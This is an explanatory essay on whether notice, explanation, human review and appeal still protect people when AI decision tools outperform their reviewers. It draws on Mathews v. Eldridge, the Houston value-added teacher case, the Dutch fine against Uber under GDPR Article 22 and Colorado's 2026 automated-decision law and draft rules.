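# Whether notice, explanation, human review and appeal still protect people when AI outperforms the reviewer

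## What the four safeguards are for and what each assumes

Notice, explanation, human review and appeal are the four procedures that usually protect a person when an automated system takes part in a decision about them. Public agencies, employers and banks use such systems to set benefits, rank job applicants, score borrowers and flag suspected fraud. Courts and lawmakers developed the procedures for human officials and later applied them to narrow tools, which do one bounded task such as scoring credit. A trained person could usually find these tools' mistakes by going back to the file. Some systems now do certain tasks better than the people an institution would assign to check them. Whether the four procedures still protect anyone when that happens depends on what they are for and what they assume about the reviewer.

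Suppose a man with a bad back applies to a state agency for a disability benefit, and the agency runs his file through software that recommends refusal. Notice means that the agency tells him it is using, or has used, an automated system to decide his case. Explanation means that it gives him reasons, such as medical reports suggesting that he could do desk work. Explanation can also mean the reasons a caseworker receives for the software's output, which may differ from those the man receives. Human review means that a caseworker checks the recommendation, before or after it takes effect, and can change it. Replacing it with her own decision is called an override. An appeal is a second decision, made at the man's request by someone with the power to reverse the first.

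Each step depends on the one before. Without notice he doesn't know there is anything to question, and without reasons he cannot tell whether to send a new X-ray or a corrected job history. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that US government agencies give notice twice. They should tell the public before adopting a system, while there is still time to challenge the system as a whole, and they should tell each individual enough to know what to present in a challenge.

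### Three purposes

The usual defence of these procedures is that they help correct errors. Data about a person goes out of date, officials misread files, and the person affected is often the one who knows. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) distinguishes this instrumental value of a challenge from an intrinsic value, which is respect for the dignity of the person who brings it. On the dignity view, an institution owes people reasons and a hearing even when neither will change the result.

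A challenge can also make an institution answer for the system it runs. Katyal's *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose public health funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a private vendor began using a proprietary algorithm. She won in court because the vendor would not disclose what went into the algorithm and gave no rationale for her result. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to track how often people contest decisions, because a high rate may indicate a flaw serious enough to justify withdrawing the system.

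The same procedure usually serves all these purposes, but it can serve one without the others. A statistical audit might find more errors than a thousand hearings without showing anyone respect, and a patient official can hear someone out and treat them well but leave a wrong decision in place. So if AI makes the official a poor judge of errors, the case for review as a way to find errors weakens, while the other two cases may weaken much less, or not at all. For roughly this reason, Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to governance of whole systems.

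### What the reviewer has to be able to do

Notice requires the least. The person concerned or an adviser must be able to act on it, but little else is needed. Explanation requires a reader who can understand the output. It must also be faithful, meaning that the stated factors are the ones that actually produced the output. Human review requires a reviewer who can understand the output and recognise an error in it, and who has the time to look and the authority to change it. An appeal requires all of this of a second person, who must also be willing to disagree with the first decision.

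AI decisions are already hard to understand. Rane (2025), in *Position*, distinguishes older scoring tools, whose workings were readable but secret, from current models, whose makers cannot fully explain why they produced a given output. Disclosing how a system works would therefore have solved the older problem but does not solve the newer one. Rane concludes that AI in its current form should not make decisions to which due process applies. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a person can sometimes test an answer without knowing how it was reached. It does hold where the reasons are the only thing the person can dispute.

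How easily people can recognise an error depends on its kind. Landau and colleagues list several kinds. An agency may hold wrong facts about someone, the software may misstate the legal rule, or a probabilistic tool may be wrong in a certain share of cases even when everyone has done their job. An applicant can often spot the wrong fact and a lawyer the wrong rule, but the last kind of error leaves hardly any trace in the file.

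A reviewer can lack the authority to change a decision even where a review exists on paper. In the benefits programme at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a federal examiner reviewed every state agency decision to end someone's disability payments. An examiner who thought the agency had been too harsh could not restore the payments, only send the file back, and the agency was free to reaffirm its decision.

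### Mathews v. Eldridge and the value of a second look

Eldridge had received those payments since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 the state agency wrote to him that it had tentatively found him no longer disabled, gave its reasons and invited more evidence. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough to establish his disability. The payments stopped. He could have asked for reconsideration, then for a hearing before an administrative law judge, and finally for review by a court. Instead he sued at once, on the ground that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the money stopped. (The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law", and benefits of this kind count as property. The guarantee binds government bodies, so a private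 lender's decision generally falls outside it.)

To settle how much procedure the government owed him, the U.S. Supreme Court weighed three things:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure takes it away by mistake, together with the probable value of any extra safeguard;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that extra procedure would require.

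The Court ruled against Eldridge. Disability payments, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, so the Court thought claimants would probably suffer less hardship while waiting for a hearing. Disability decisions relied mostly on written medical reports, and the Court thought an oral hearing would add little to them. Hearings on demand would also cost money that might otherwise go to deserving claimants. Justice Brennan, in dissent, called the point about hardship speculative and noted that the Eldridges' furniture had been repossessed and the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

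AI disturbs the middle factor. The Court's phrase was "the probable value, if any" of additional safeguards, and the "if any" turns out to matter. Let the first decider be wrong in a share *p* of cases. A reviewer then reverses a share *h* of the wrong decisions and, by mistake, a share *f* of the right ones. The number of errors that review removes per case, on balance, is

$$p\,h-(1-p)\,f$$

If the first decider gets 20 cases in 100 wrong, and the reviewer corrects half of those but wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the right decisions, review removes 10 errors and adds 4. If a system that gets only 2 cases in 100 wrong replaces the first decider, the same reviewer removes 1 error and adds about 5, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right decisions to overturn. If the reviewer decides every case afresh and always has the last word, the final accuracy is the reviewer's own,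 so review lowers accuracy whenever the reviewer is less accurate than the first decider.

Many tools in use have been bad enough to make review worthwhile, because a competent reviewer could find many errors. Rane describes software that Idaho used to set support budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Its developers had built it on 733 records, and the state itself estimated that it gave 15 per cent of people too little.

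Even with a much better first decider, an appeal can keep some of its value, partly because people do not appeal at random. In the disability programme, the parties cited reversal rates ranging from 58.6 per cent, for appeals against reconsidered decisions, to 3.3 per cent on the broadest measure. If the people who appeal are mostly those with a real grievance, *p* is far higher among appeals than overall, and the sum can come out positive again. But this requires people to be able to tell a wrong refusal from a right one, so it depends on notice and explanation. An appeal may also bring in facts that the first decider never had, so even a reviewer who is generally less accurate than a machine may have evidence that the machine lacked. Claimants in the disability programme could submit new evidence at any stage, and roughly 30 to 40 per cent of appealed cases involved fresh medical examinations,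 which is one reason the U.S. Supreme Court put little weight on the reversal rates.

This arithmetic leaves no room for respect or answerability. Mashaw made a similar complaint the year of the decision in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976), arguing that the Court had concentrated on questions of technique and neglected the values that due process reflects.

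Citron applied the test to government software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She argued that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right, a form of automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough checking). She also argued that courts would refuse to pay for an expert to examine the code, because they would weigh the whole cost against one claimant's benefit, even though a corrected program serves every later claimant at almost no extra cost. She proposed structured quality control of the systems themselves to replace part of what hearings could no longer do.

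### The Houston teachers

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas later considered the point about inspecting software in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a dispute over teachers' jobs. From 2011 to 2015 the district rated many of its teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which compared the growth in their students' test results with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its method secret, even from the district. In 2012 the district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it defined effectiveness by the score. Teachers and their union sued, and the ruling depended on whether a teacher could check the score.

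No teacher could verify her own score. The district admitted that it did not audit the scores it bought and that any teacher who tried to recompute hers would fail. The plaintiffs' expert also failed, despite having far greater access to the code than a teacher would get. Even a known mistake would remain for a while, because correcting one score meant paying to rerun the analysis for the entire district, which could change everyone else's scores.

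The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. Due process had required that the controllers have a chance "to test on their own behalf", and he held that the teachers needed the same chance, which general descriptions of the method did not give them. He did not order SAS to disclose its code. If the algorithm had to stay secret, the remedy was to overturn the policy of using it to end contracts.

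The decision only let the procedural claim go to trial, and the parties then settled. The judge used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had applied its own formula correctly to the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the score measured good teaching, because the Constitution lets a government use imprecise tools and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district promised not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores for as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them.

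The court, then, wanted a way to verify the score. The reviewer does not need better judgement than the model, because even someone who could never have designed the model can rerun it and check whether the same score comes out. This protection does not weaken as the model improves, but it catches only errors in data and calculation.

### The competence gap

Secrecy was the obstacle in Houston, and access to the code and data would have removed most of it. Even full access does not remove the competence gap, which is the difference in accuracy on a task between a system and the person reviewing it. A highly capable system is one that does a task, or many tasks, better than the people assigned to check it.

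AI systems now outscore doctors on some diagnostic tests, and theoretical physics offers a clear example of AI outperforming its reviewers. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on fifty unpublished research calculations, and the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. They had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but each time they rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions and accepted the machine's answer. Had those first marks been overrides, they would have replaced right answers with wrong ones, which is the *f* in the formula above. The physicists corrected their mistakes, but they had time, deep knowledge of the problem and a definite answer to compare with their own, and a caseworker reviewing a benefits file seldom has all three.

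An AI that outperforms its reviewer on one task may not do so on another. Chandra and colleagues tested AI on calculations with verifiable answers, and they still think physicists are better at choosing which problems deserve attention and at changing course when a problem proves too hard.

The competence gap is different from two other strains on procedure, volume and breadth. Volume is a strain when decisions arrive faster than anybody can read them. A caseworker with hundreds of files a day misses errors that she would find if she had an hour for one file, and more staff would help. Breadth is a strain when one system works across many specialisms. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their fifty problems, but each problem came from someone who knew that part of the field, so the remedy is to send each output to the right specialist. A competence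 gap remains after an institution has taken both steps. The right specialist, even with a free week, is still wrong more often than the system, and hiring another one like her does not by itself close the gap.

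## Uber's automatic driver deactivations and the European rule against machine-only decisions

According to the Dutch data protection authority, Uber's software closed the accounts of some drivers in Europe between 2018 and 2022 after flagging them for suspected fraud or low passenger ratings, and nobody assessed the cases first. In August 2026 the authority announced a fine of €824,990,000. The lack of any review is a simpler problem than a reviewer who is less accurate than the software. A person could have checked this narrow tool's work, so the European rules on human review suited it well, but they would be less suited to a much better fraud detector.

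### From 171 complaints to a fine

Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026), reports that Uber's software suspended drivers it flagged for fraud, either for taking needless detours to raise the fare or for accepting trips they did not intend to complete. These suspensions were temporary. The authority found that the software also temporarily suspended accounts with low ratings and, if the ratings stayed low, closed them permanently, which left those drivers unable to earn through Uber.

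The case began in France, where 171 drivers turned to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Ligue filed a collective complaint with the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, in 2020 and added to it in 2021, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch regulator led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. A Swiss group, PersonalData.io, had helped the drivers seek data about the decisions affecting their work, and Sterling traces the Dutch investigation to that effort.

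The authority found two infringements, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers and had not told them enough about this. Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". It puts the fine at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The legal maximum is 4 per cent.

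Uber rejects much of this. It told Sterling that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years and other grounds, including all the suspensions for suspected fraud. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026) points out that the authority has published no total of its own. In ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber described the policies as "discontinued years ago" and said that drivers now have human reviews and a chance to appeal. The authority agrees that the infringements have stopped. Uber has appealed against the fine, and there was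 no final court decision when the EDPB published its summary on 8 October 2026, so it is still in dispute whether software alone ever closed an account permanently.

### What Article 22 forbids

The ban on fully automated decisions is in Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The most detailed official reading of those words is *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) by the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

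In this sense, a decision is an outcome for a particular person. One of the guidelines' examples is a speeding fine imposed automatically on a camera's evidence, without any need to profile the driver's character or habits.

Whether a decision is solely automated depends on what people do before it takes effect. If a bank employee decides on a loan after looking at a computer-generated profile, the decision falls outside Article 22. If an algorithm refuses the loan and the applicant gets the answer at once, it falls inside. A company cannot escape by paying someone to pass on the machine's output. The reviewer has to be someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision", and has to consider all the relevant data. (The UK's replacement for Article 22, in force since February 2026, puts a similar test into the statute itself, with the words "no meaningful human involvement",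 as Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions* sets out.)

Cancelling a contract or refusing someone child benefit has a legal effect. Refusing someone credit or a job can have a similarly significant effect. The Dutch authority decided that closing the account a driver uses to earn a living can too.

The Article 29 Working Party reads Article 22 as a general prohibition that binds the company whether or not anyone objects, even though the article is worded as a right, which a driver might have to invoke. This reading is important for drivers who do not know that software suspended them.

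Article 22 applies regardless of how accurate the software is. The authority's public statements give no error rate for Uber's flags, and none is needed to establish an infringement. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, links the rule to human dignity because it protects a person from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". On that view, an almost perfect fraud detector would be as unlawful as a poor one. But the guidelines also call for a competent reviewer who looks at the data, which makes most sense if the reviewer is supposed to find mistakes.

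### The exceptions, and what a person can then ask for

Companies may still make solely automated decisions in three situations. The first is when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person. The Article 29 Working Party interprets "necessary" strictly, so this exception doesn't apply if a less intrusive method would work. But the Working Party accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. The second is when EU or national law authorises the decision, for instance to detect fraud or tax evasion. The third is when the person gives explicit consent.

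A company that relies on a contract or consent must offer at least three things: human intervention, a chance for the person to give their view, and a way to contest the decision. These amount to human review on request and something close to an appeal. But the GDPR requires human intervention "on the part of the controller", the organisation responsible for the decision, so an Uber employee could review Uber's suspension. A driver who wants an independent reviewer has to go to a regulator or a court.

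Notice and explanation come from Articles 13 and 15. Article 13 requires a company to tell people, when it collects their data, that it makes solely automated decisions about them. The company must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. Article 15 lets people ask for that information later, along with the data the company holds about them.

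A decision that a competent person reviews before it takes effect is not solely automated, so the driver has no right under Article 22 to further human review. The reviewer's competence therefore determines both whether the prohibition applies and, where a company relies on an exception, whether the review it offers is good enough.

In an earlier case, decided in April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to determine what counted as review. Uber had deactivated several drivers for fraud and refused their requests for information. It said that a risk team in Kraków had investigated every fraud signal by hand. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court thought Uber had not shown this to be much more than a "purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers, and Uber could not point to cases in which the team had contacted a blocked driver and used the conversation to decide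 whether to close the account. Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, also reports that the court rejected the "human in the loop" defence and did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold relevant information.

### Two rulings that widened the rights

Later that year the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered another kind of case in which a human was involved but decided little. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a bank employee had then refused the loan. On 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court held that the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). Otherwise the agency, which knew how it had produced the score, would have owed the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the bank would have owed an explanation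 it could not give.

SCHUFA's score and the bank's refusal came from separate companies, but similar reasoning could apply within a single company. If an Uber employee had almost always followed a fraud score when deciding whether to close accounts, the score would arguably have counted as the decision. This is awkward for highly capable systems, because the more accurate a score is, the more sensible it is to draw strongly on it, and the more likely it is to fall under the prohibition.

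The second ruling, on 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22), concerned what a company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Article 29 Working Party had read Article 15 as a right to general information, such as the factors a system uses and their overall weight, not to an explanation of a particular decision. The Court of Justice went further and held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A formula alone is not enough, because few people could use it. The Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the outcome might be enough.

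A company that claims a trade secret must still give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling about three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. Such a rule could have helped the teachers in Houston, since even their employer did not know how the vendor calculated their scores.

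### Why the safeguards suited Uber's software

Suppose Uber's software suspends a driver for a detour. If Uber tells him that software made the decision and which trip caused it, he can reply that the usual bridge was closed, or that the passenger asked to stop at a pharmacy. A reviewer can compare the route with a map, read the messages, and restore the account if the accusation is wrong. Because she is judging one accusation with evidence that bears on it, she does not need to understand the software or be better than it at spotting fraud in general.

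Deactivations for low ratings are harder to review. A reviewer can see that a run of bad ratings came from one evening of roadworks, but she can seldom tell whether a passenger marked a driver down for his accent. The minimum rating is a policy choice by the company, so checking the arithmetic does not settle whether that minimum is fair. She could still find many of the worst mistakes, and a driver could help her by explaining what happened.

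The timing of review also matters. Verdier wanted a person to look at the case before the suspension, while a right to contest helps only afterward. Eldridge had the same complaint about his disability payments, because a later hearing would not help him pay this month's rent. A short suspension before review may be reasonable if a driver is cheating passengers, since waiting would let the cheating continue, but it becomes harder to justify with each day that nobody reviews it.

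### A fraud detector that no reviewer can check

Suppose Uber had a far better detector, trained on millions of trips. It flags combinations of small signals, such as how long a driver hesitates before accepting, how the phone moves and which offers come before a cancellation. No single trip looks suspicious. Later evidence shows that 98 out of 100 flags are correct, while trained investigators who study the same records do much worse.

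The duty to give notice would still work, because it does not depend on anyone's ability to judge the software's output. Drivers who know that software suspended them can complain together, as the French drivers did, and a regulator can look for a pattern across their cases.

The right to see and correct personal data would still give drivers some protection. According to the Article 29 Working Party, it covers both the input data and the resulting profile. A driver might discover that a faulty phone had recorded journeys he never made. But he would have nothing to correct if the records were all accurate and the inference from them was wrong.

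Explanations would lose more of their value. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, argues that explanations added afterwards to a complex model only approximate its reasoning, so they give people no reliable basis for overturning an unfair decision. He would limit fully automated decisions to models simple enough to follow step by step. His objection is strong against a list of supposed reasons but somewhat weaker against the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. For example, Uber could rerun the detector with four fewer cancellations and truthfully report that the driver would have kept his account, without anyone having to understand the model. But many changes might have saved the account, and Uber would choose which one to report. The driver also would not learn whether his cancellations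 were evidence of fraud.

Human intervention would change the most. The reviewer still has the authority to restore the account, but from the records alone she cannot tell the two innocent drivers from the 98 guilty ones. If she follows her own judgement, she will reinstate many cheats and may still miss the innocent drivers. If she always defers to the detector, her review is symbolic. She is most useful when a driver brings evidence the detector never had, such as a hospital letter explaining a week of cancelled trips. The right to express a view may therefore protect drivers more than a second look at the file does, at least when they have new evidence.

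A court would also find it harder to tell whether a review was real. A perfect reviewer would confirm 98 of every 100 flags and someone who approved everything would confirm 100, so the court could learn little from approval rates. It could still ask, as in the 2023 case, whether anyone had contacted the driver and whether the answer had ever made a difference.

The remaining duties concern the detector as a whole. The GDPR requires a company to assess the risks before using a system like this, and the Article 29 Working Party recommends regular accuracy checks and audits for bias. Testers can compare the detector's flags with cases in which the truth later emerged, even if they could not have judged those cases themselves. They might find that the detector is wrong unusually often about drivers who share a car. That finding would help later drivers who share a car and might reopen old cases,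 but it would not identify every driver the detector had wrongly suspended.

Whether the prohibition itself applies depends on what "competence" means. If it means training and a recognised position, Uber could satisfy the guidelines with a reviewer who has no real chance of noticing a mistake. If it means the ability to tell when the output is wrong, nobody could review this detector competently from the records, and each suspension based only on its flag would count as solely automated. Uber would then need one of the exceptions. If it relied on a contract or consent, it would have to offer human intervention that nobody could competently provide. The stricter reading is closer to the guidelines' wording, since they call for competence in addition to authority. But it could also rule out a detector that wrongly accuses fewer drivers than the investigators who would replace it. A law authorising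 the detector might avoid this problem, because Article 22 then requires "suitable measures" without listing them, although the guidelines expect human intervention there too.

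## Colorado's 2026 law and its definition of meaningful human review

The European guidelines call for a competent reviewer but leave competence undefined. Colorado's law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, defines an adequate review more fully, with five conditions for anyone who reviews an automated decision. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. The conditions make sense for a narrow tool, but one of them, that the reviewer must not default to the system's output, is harder to justify when that output is usually better than the reviewer's own judgement.

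### What the act requires and what it dropped

The act covers software that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. The output has to be more than a trivial factor and has to affect the outcome. A tool that only ranks or recommends can therefore fall under the act even if a person makes the final decision. The act calls an organisation that uses such a tool a deployer, and gives it four main duties:

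- Before using the tool, it must give notice, though a prominent public notice or link is enough.
- Within 30 days of a refusal or other adverse outcome, it must describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language. It must also tell the person how to find out which product it used and what types and sources of data went in.
- On request, it must explain how to correct factual errors in that data. This does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores.
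- On request, it must offer "meaningful human review" and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The act would probably not have helped most of the Uber drivers. It covers only work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, and it leaves out activities related to fraud prevention.

The 2026 law replaces a broader one from 2024, the Colorado AI Act, which never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the older act as the first comprehensive state AI statute in the US. Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a senator introduced the replacement bill on 1 May 2026, the Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57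 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

The new act omits the duty of reasonable care, the mandatory risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). The programmes and assessments were forms of system-level oversight, which means testing, approving or auditing a system as a whole. Like the accuracy checks on the hypothetical fraud detector, they can expose patterns of error that no caseworker could spot. The legislature therefore removed the protections that depend least on a reviewer's skill while keeping human review, which depends on it heavily. Developers must still tell deployers about a tool's known limitations and how to monitor it, but deployers no longer have to assess it themselves.

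Enforcement will be light. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, since the act gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, a deployer will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act. For the first fiscal year, the legislature gave his department $46,190 and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### Unfinished rules and a paused lawsuit

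The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. His office published a first draft in August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). On its rulemaking page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office promised a revised draft by 23 September, but it published the revision on 6 October. The rules were still in draft at the public hearing on 26 October. Business groups pressed for changes and complained about the short time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other advocacy groups wanted stronger rules. The August draft describes a reviewer's work in detail, but the final rules may differ.

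A lawsuit could delay enforcement further. Elon Musk's xAI sued in federal court to block the 2024 act. In April 2026 xAI, the US Justice Department and the attorney general jointly asked for a pause, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted it, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports. The order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) also covers any replacement act from the same legislative session, which includes SB 26-189. It gives xAI 28 days after the adoption of final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction. The attorney general cannot pursue violations that occur before the court rules on that request or in the 14 days after the ruling. Unless the court changes its order, deployers' duties will begin on 1 January, before anyone can enforce them.

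### The conditions for a reviewer

One example in the August draft is a property company whose software predicts whether tenants will pay their rent. Suppose the software predicts this better than anyone on the staff. It predicts that one tenant will not pay, the company declines to renew her lease, and she asks for a review.

The reviewer must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The August draft adds that, where feasible, she must not be the person who made the decision or that person's subordinate. Senior managers must not steer her, and the company must protect her from retaliation. These requirements don't become harder to meet as the software improves, but the authority to change or override decisions also lets a less accurate reviewer undo a correct one.

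The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence available. In the draft's example, the software had data on several alleged violations of the rental agreement but not on the investigators' decision to clear the tenant of some of them. Of the five conditions, this one remains the most useful when the system is highly capable, but only while there is evidence the system doesn't have. Once software can process a tenant's letters as well as payment history, a reviewer who rereads those letters will add less.

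The draft would also require reviewers to be trained in objective decision-making, the information the tool considers, and enough of the subject itself to recognise when further evidence would help. If the tool is narrow, this training could enable a reviewer to judge cases better than the tool. It cannot do that where even experienced specialists are less accurate than the software. It could still teach reviewers which cases the software handles badly, but only if somebody has tested the software to find out, and the new act does not require the property company to do so.

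The reviewer must have enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the categories of data used and the principal factors that produced it. She has no right to the source code or the model's internal numbers. The principal factors in an old-fashioned scorecard might be three late payments and a low income, but a similar list for a large model may be only an approximation. The act does not define how accurate the list has to be.

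The August draft is stricter about the explanation the tenant receives. The explanation must state the principal reasons specifically and disclose any score, and a deployer that cannot accurately explain those reasons violates the act. Taken literally, this would keep many opaque systems out of housing and hiring, however accurate they were. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the October draft, shows why specific reasons matter. An applicant can do little if he is told only that an employer considered "employment information". If the employer tells him that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, he can dispute the record or how the employer applied the requirement. The comment also distinguishes the factors behind an output from the institution's reasons for acting on it, which the institution can always give truthfully. The property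 company could say that it declines to renew whenever the predicted risk exceeds 10 per cent, even if nobody can explain why this tenant's risk is 12 per cent.

### Independent judgement against accuracy

The remaining condition is that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". If the software is more accurate than she is on the same evidence, she would make fewer errors by accepting every output than by following her own view, but the law seems to forbid her from doing so.

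The word "default" may only rule out accepting the output without looking at the case. A reviewer could then read the whole file, find nothing the software had missed, and confirm the decision because the software's record is better than hers. She would have used her judgement to decide whether to trust the software, not whether the tenant will pay. On a stricter interpretation, she has to reach her own conclusion about the tenant and act on it. The tenant then gets a second decision, but one that is less accurate on average.

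The more permissive interpretation is sensible, but a regulator would struggle to tell a review that satisfies it from rubber-stamping, as with the hypothetical fraud detector. The August draft would require deployers to keep timestamps, a record of the evidence available and the reviewer's written reasons. These records might show that the reviewer considered the evidence, but they would hardly show that it could have changed her mind. The draft also treats a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful, but when the software is highly accurate and there is no new evidence, a reversal is more likely to be a mistake.

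A better approach elsewhere in the draft has the reviewer first work out what kind of review could change the outcome. If the software may have malfunctioned, the company can correct it and run the case again. If it lacked important information, or the case was unusual, the reviewer considers the tenant's evidence. She only has to find out whether the software worked properly and had the right facts, which is much easier than predicting rent payments better than it does.

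This approach doesn't settle every case. The draft also imagines a tenant who has no violations and has always paid on time. The tenant's data is all correct, but the software still predicts that the tenant won't pay. The reviewer suspects a malfunction and has someone audit the software. If the audit finds nothing wrong, the prediction might rest on a real pattern that the reviewer cannot see, or it might be one of the software's rare mistakes. In another example, about a shop's credit card, the draft lets a reviewer confirm a refusal without re-examining the evidence, because the software had worked properly and the applicant's credit score was below a fixed threshold, which anyone can check. If the company reviewed the tenant's case the same way, any mistake made by properly functioning software would stand.

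The draft also forbids using automated decision-making technology to assist in the review. This would prevent a company from using one opaque tool to approve another, but it would also deny the reviewer help that might narrow the gap in competence between the reviewer and the AI.

The right to a review may weaken as the software improves. Under the draft, whether a review is commercially reasonable would depend partly on how much value an examination of the evidence would add. The U.S. Supreme Court similarly asked how much an extra hearing would add when it considered Eldridge's disability benefits. Where the harm is severe and irreversible, such as the loss of a home, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable, but the company can rebut this by showing that a review could not change the outcome. The company would have to prove this with specific evidence, but that would be easier with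 a very accurate system.

A better argument for independent review is that some errors matter more than others. Colorado's review happens only when someone requests it after an adverse outcome, so it can turn a refusal into an approval but not the reverse. Suppose wrongly losing a home is nine times as bad as wrongly letting an unreliable tenant stay. A reviewer who wants to minimise harm should then reverse any refusal that she thinks has more than a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. She would make more mistakes than the software but might cause less harm. The company could reduce harm further by making its software more lenient to everyone, which would keep the benefit of its accuracy. But companies usually choose a cut-off to protect their own income, and the act doesn't require them to weigh what tenants lose.

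The October draft raises a related problem about when software has influenced a decision at all. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the draft presumes influence whenever the decision-maker looked at an output about the person and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that this "penalizes accuracy", since a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. The objection has some merit, because two deciders who are each right 95 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree in about 90 per cent of yes-or-no cases without either influencing the other. But the deployer is the one that knows how its staff reached a decision, and the draft lets it rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review.

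### How other laws handle reliance on the machine

The EU's AI Act, which is separate from the GDPR, sets oversight duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias and override them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. EU legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 suits a highly capable system somewhat better than Colorado's definition, because someone can be aware of automation bias and still have good reason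 to rely on the system.

The UK has moved further from the GDPR's general prohibition. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR permit most decisions without meaningful human involvement, but set tighter limits on those that use sensitive data. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond and, if they ask, provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Human review before the decision therefore matters less, but if the AI outperforms human reviewers, it also outperforms the person who intervenes afterwards.

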